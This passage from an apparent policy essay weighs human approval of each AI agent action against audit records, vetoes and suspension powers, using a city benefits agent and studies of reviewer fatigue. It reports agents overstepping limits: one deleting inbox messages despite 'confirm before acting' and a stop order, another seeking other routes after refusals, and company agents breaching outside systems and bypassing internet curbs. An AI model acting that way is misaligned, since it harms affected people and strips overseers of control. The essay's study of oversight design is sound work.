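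The programmers improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw how their earlier work turned out. They also caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison uses very few cases. Still, if only one case in 200 is wrong, an official approving the city's deductions will almost always have just seen a correct one.

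Misleading advice can make experts perform worse than they would alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% for very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% for inexperienced ones.

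All of these studies used staged tasks, as do most studies of reviewers, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Real officials have more at stake and know their work better, but they also handle more cases and encounter fewer errors.

### What workload does to review

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a study of 86 deployed AI systems, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation. The people who do this evaluation are often overloaded. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on a setting that approved everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In another 31, the prompt showed a command without making clear what it would do. Of the 16 participants in a study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always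 Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only three read the prompts carefully.

Asking a person to review decisions more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of reviewers who tire, not data from real reviewers. Suppose the agent sends Peter Hall, the senior benefits officer, its 200 riskiest cases each month, and 20 of them are wrong. He reads them carefully and catches 80% of the errors, which is 16. If the agent instead sends him 1,000 cases with 30 errors and he hurries, he may catch only 40%, which is 12.

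*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the decline can go unnoticed for a long time because nothing visibly fails when a reviewer stops paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which would reveal it. They also recommend that reviewers have nothing to gain from approving the work. If the benefits office has a target for money recovered, for example, its own staff shouldn't approve deductions.

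### An illustrative comparison

The choice between approval and records can be put in simple terms. Let c be the share of errors that reviewers catch before the agent acts. Let d be the share that audits and appeals find afterwards, and r the share of the harm from those errors that the city can undo. If every error does the same harm, and the total is H, then:

- Approval leaves harm of (1 − c) × H.
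- Records leave harm of (1 − d × r) × H.

Records limit harm at least as well as approval when d × r is at least c.

Suppose the agent takes £100 too much from each of 100 tenants in a month, a total of £10,000. The figures for d and r below are invented, and two of the values for c come from the experiments.

| Situation | c | d | r | Harm left with approval | Harm left with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
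| Hurried reviewers, nearly full refunds | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.95 | £7,000 | £4,300 |
| Reviewers like Yan's, who approved each action | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 | £4,000 | £4,300 |
| Reviewers with the best display that Hossain and colleagues tested | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.95 | £2,400 | £4,300 |
| Hurried reviewers, half of the harm undone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | £7,000 | £7,000 |
| Hurried reviewers, nothing undone | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | £7,000 | £10,000 |

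Records do better in the first row because the reviewers are bad at catching errors and money is easy to return. Good reviewers do better than records even when the city refunds nearly everything it finds. When the harm can't be undone, auditors can't repair any of it, however many errors they find in the records.

A d of 0.6 is generous. An auditor who checks 600 of the 4,000 cases at random would see about 15 of the 100 errors. Tenants' appeals, and searches of the log for other cases with the same cause, would have to reveal another 45 to reach 60. If few tenants appeal, d could easily fall below 0.3, and records would then do worse than even the hurried reviewers.

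Auditors can also miss errors, as other reviewers do. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether an agent's finished answer was correct. A new display helped 12 participants find errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed, and they were more confident when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The city's auditors have an advantage when a tenant has told them what to look for.

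The city could also use both methods. If reviewers and auditors miss errors independently, the harm left is (1 − c) × (1 − d × r) × H, or about £3,000 with the figures in the first row. Their misses probably won't be independent, since the same wrong payroll figure can mislead both. The city should also keep approved cases in the pool for audit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a review of US food assistance payments in which AI flagged likely errors for staff to correct and ordinary reviewers checked other cases. The results were worse when staff failed to correct flagged errors than when the AI missed some, because flagged cases got no second review.

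### Costs, delay and lessons

Approving every case takes 400 hours a month, which costs £10,000 at £25 an hour. That is as much as the total harm from errors in the example, and hurried reviewers would prevent only £3,000 of it. Auditing 600 cases takes 60 hours and hearing 200 appeals takes 100, which together cost £4,000. With the figures in the first row, this recovers £5,700 for tenants. Here, a pound taken from a poor tenant counts the same as a pound of the city's budget, but the city may well decide that the tenant's pound matters more.

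A system's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 4,000 cases a month and six minutes per review, the difference is 38 hours of work a month.

Reviewers also refuse actions that they should allow. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers with the best display refused about 14% of legitimate requests. At that rate, the city's officials would block around 550 correct deductions a month. The true number might be much lower, since half the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to be suspicious.

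Delay weakens the case for relying on records alone. A tenant who gets £100 back in May may have missed her rent in March and borrowed from a relative. The longer the city takes to repay her, the larger the share of the harm that repayment can't undo, so r falls with time.

However, recording and explaining one error can prevent others. Suppose one fault in the payroll feed causes 40 of the 100 monthly errors, and auditors find it after the first month. Even if the city cannot undo any errors, 100 tenants suffer one in the first month and 60 in each of the next five, for a total of 400. If reviewers instead catch 30% of errors every month but nobody looks for the cause, the total is 420. The city could learn the same lesson from reviewers' refusals, but only if reviewers wrote down their reasons and somebody studied them.

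### Harm that nobody can undo

The comparison goes wrong if the city counts errors instead of harm. Suppose 95 of the 100 errors cost a tenant £100 each, and the other five each lead to an eviction that does £20,000 of harm. The city can almost completely reverse 95% of the errors it finds, so records look like a good choice. But the evictions account for £100,000 of the £109,500 total. Using records, the city would repair only about £5,400 of the total harm, while reviewers who caught 30% of errors of both kinds would prevent about £32,900.

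Computer records can make an action look more reversible than it is. A programmer can restore yesterday's database, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that restoring a system can leave outside consequences in place. For example, if a city's agent has told a landlord that his tenant is in debt, the landlord will still know after the letter is deleted from the city's files.

Magentic-UI, the browsing agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied, already asks for approval only before actions it can't reverse. Before allowing an action, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also considered whether they could undo it, and the paper suggests that prompts should show this information. Fewer prompts would leave reviewers more time for each one, but someone has to correctly identify beforehand which actions can be reversed.

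The city can also make each deduction reversible for 14 days by holding the money in a separate account. Like sending the letter earlier, this would let a tenant stop a mistake before she lost anything for good, but only if she opened the letter in time.

A veto is not enough to prevent every irreversible harm. Reviewers who catch 30% of wrongful evictions let the other 70% through. Better displays and fewer cases might reduce that to a quarter, but too many families would still lose their homes. If the city can't tolerate the errors that remain after both approval and audit, it should follow the ICRC's approach and keep the agent out of the decision.

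### Harm faster than any complaint

Some systems do damage before anyone can complain, and often before anyone can use a veto. The operator of a C-RAM may have only seconds to use one. In September 2026, OpenAI took hours to stop the training run in which a model had reached a public chatbot, even though monitoring software had already raised the alarm.

Only software is fast enough to block such actions one by one. Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that tracks where an agent's files came from and compares each proposed action with the user's authorisation. It detected 89% of the violations in their test. When it also blocked actions it classified as forbidden or couldn't assess, the share of cases in which one agent caused a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The city's coded limits work similarly. The city could add a rule that suspends the agent if it starts more than 300 deductions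 in a day, more than twice its usual number, and keeps it suspended until an official has found out why.

Because people set these limits in advance, the limits resemble a record of intent that can also stop actions. They can't deal with harm that nobody anticipated. A person who can halt the whole system is still useful in those cases, even after the first hundred mistakes.

### When the system or its operator ignores a finding

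Vetoes and audit findings are useless if they are ignored. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests for permission, and the agent tried another approach. In both cases, the person objected, but the agent still had the access it needed to continue.

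A reliable veto restricts the agent's access, so it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. If the payment system stops accepting the agent's instructions, the payments stop whether or not the agent agrees. Schulman's proposal is weaker in this respect because it relies on the model to enforce limits on its own actions.

An operator that ignores a finding is harder to deal with. Robodebt's managers could have stopped using income averages but kept using them after tribunal members had ruled against the practice. Giving the same managers more vetoes would not have helped, because the power to stop has to belong to someone with no stake in the money being collected.

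The city could give the veto to the outside auditor. If the auditor finds the agent breaking a limit and the benefits office doesn't correct it within 14 days, the payment system would refuse new deductions until the auditor confirms the correction. The benefits office would then lose money by waiting, whereas under an ordinary audit it loses nothing. An overcautious auditor could stop lawful debt collection for weeks, so the council would need a quick way to appeal. But someone has to bear the cost during a dispute, and the city can do so more easily than tenants can.

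### Is the power to withdraw a mandate a veto?

An official who could forbid all deductions at once by amendment, or cancel the agent's mandate at any moment, would in effect have a stop button. Doyle couldn't refuse one tenant's deduction, but she could prevent it by cancelling the whole mandate the day before.

DiNapoli illustrates the distinction with popcorn. A person can't decide whether a particular kernel pops, but can switch off the microwave if the popcorn starts to burn. People can likewise stop the agent in several ways, which differ in how much they halt and how soon they take effect.

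| Power | What it stops | When it takes effect | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse one action | A single deduction | Before the money moves | Somebody reads the case first |
| Suspend the agent | All new deductions | Within minutes | An alarm, and somebody available to answer it |
| Withdraw the mandate | All deductions under that mandate | At once or after notice, as the record provides | Evidence that the aim or the limits are wrong |
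| Amend the record | One kind of deduction | Once staff have changed and tested the software | A finding about the cause |
| Let the record expire | All new deductions | On a fixed date | Nothing, unless somebody wants to renew it |

Only the first power requires a person to look at every case. A city can give up that power and keep the other four, and this arrangement is much easier to defend than a system that nobody can stop. A scheme with strictly no veto would have to let the agent continue until its mandate expired, even after an auditor had shown that it was taking money unlawfully. None of the proposals for records and mandates goes that far.

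The other powers don't replace the power to refuse a single action, though. Suspending the agent to protect one tenant also stops 4,000 cases, most of them correct, so officials will hesitate to do it. Doyle might reasonably let one wrong deduction go through and refund it later, but she couldn't treat an eviction that way. Refusing a single action matters most when the harm to one person is grave and the rest of the system is working well.

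### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies used the power to suspend after their own agents had caused harm. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended a week earlier. In August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

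Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured security tests, some of which dated back to April. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

Both companies investigated what had happened and then stopped some of their work. This order of events is good evidence that records and a power to stop serve different purposes. Logs helped investigators explain the attack on Hugging Face, but even a complete log would not have prevented the next training run. A pause without records would have given the companies time but little idea what to fix.

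Neither pause prevented the original intrusions. Anthropic's first intrusions happened about three months before it disclosed them. OpenAI's first pause also didn't prevent the September incident. After that incident, OpenAI stopped most other work in which its most capable models used tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI may have fixed the causes it found in July and missed others.

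In each case, the company decided for itself when to stop and when to restart. Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had entered could complain but couldn't suspend anything. METR could investigate and publish, but it couldn't order a pause or decide whether OpenAI's remedies were good enough to end one.
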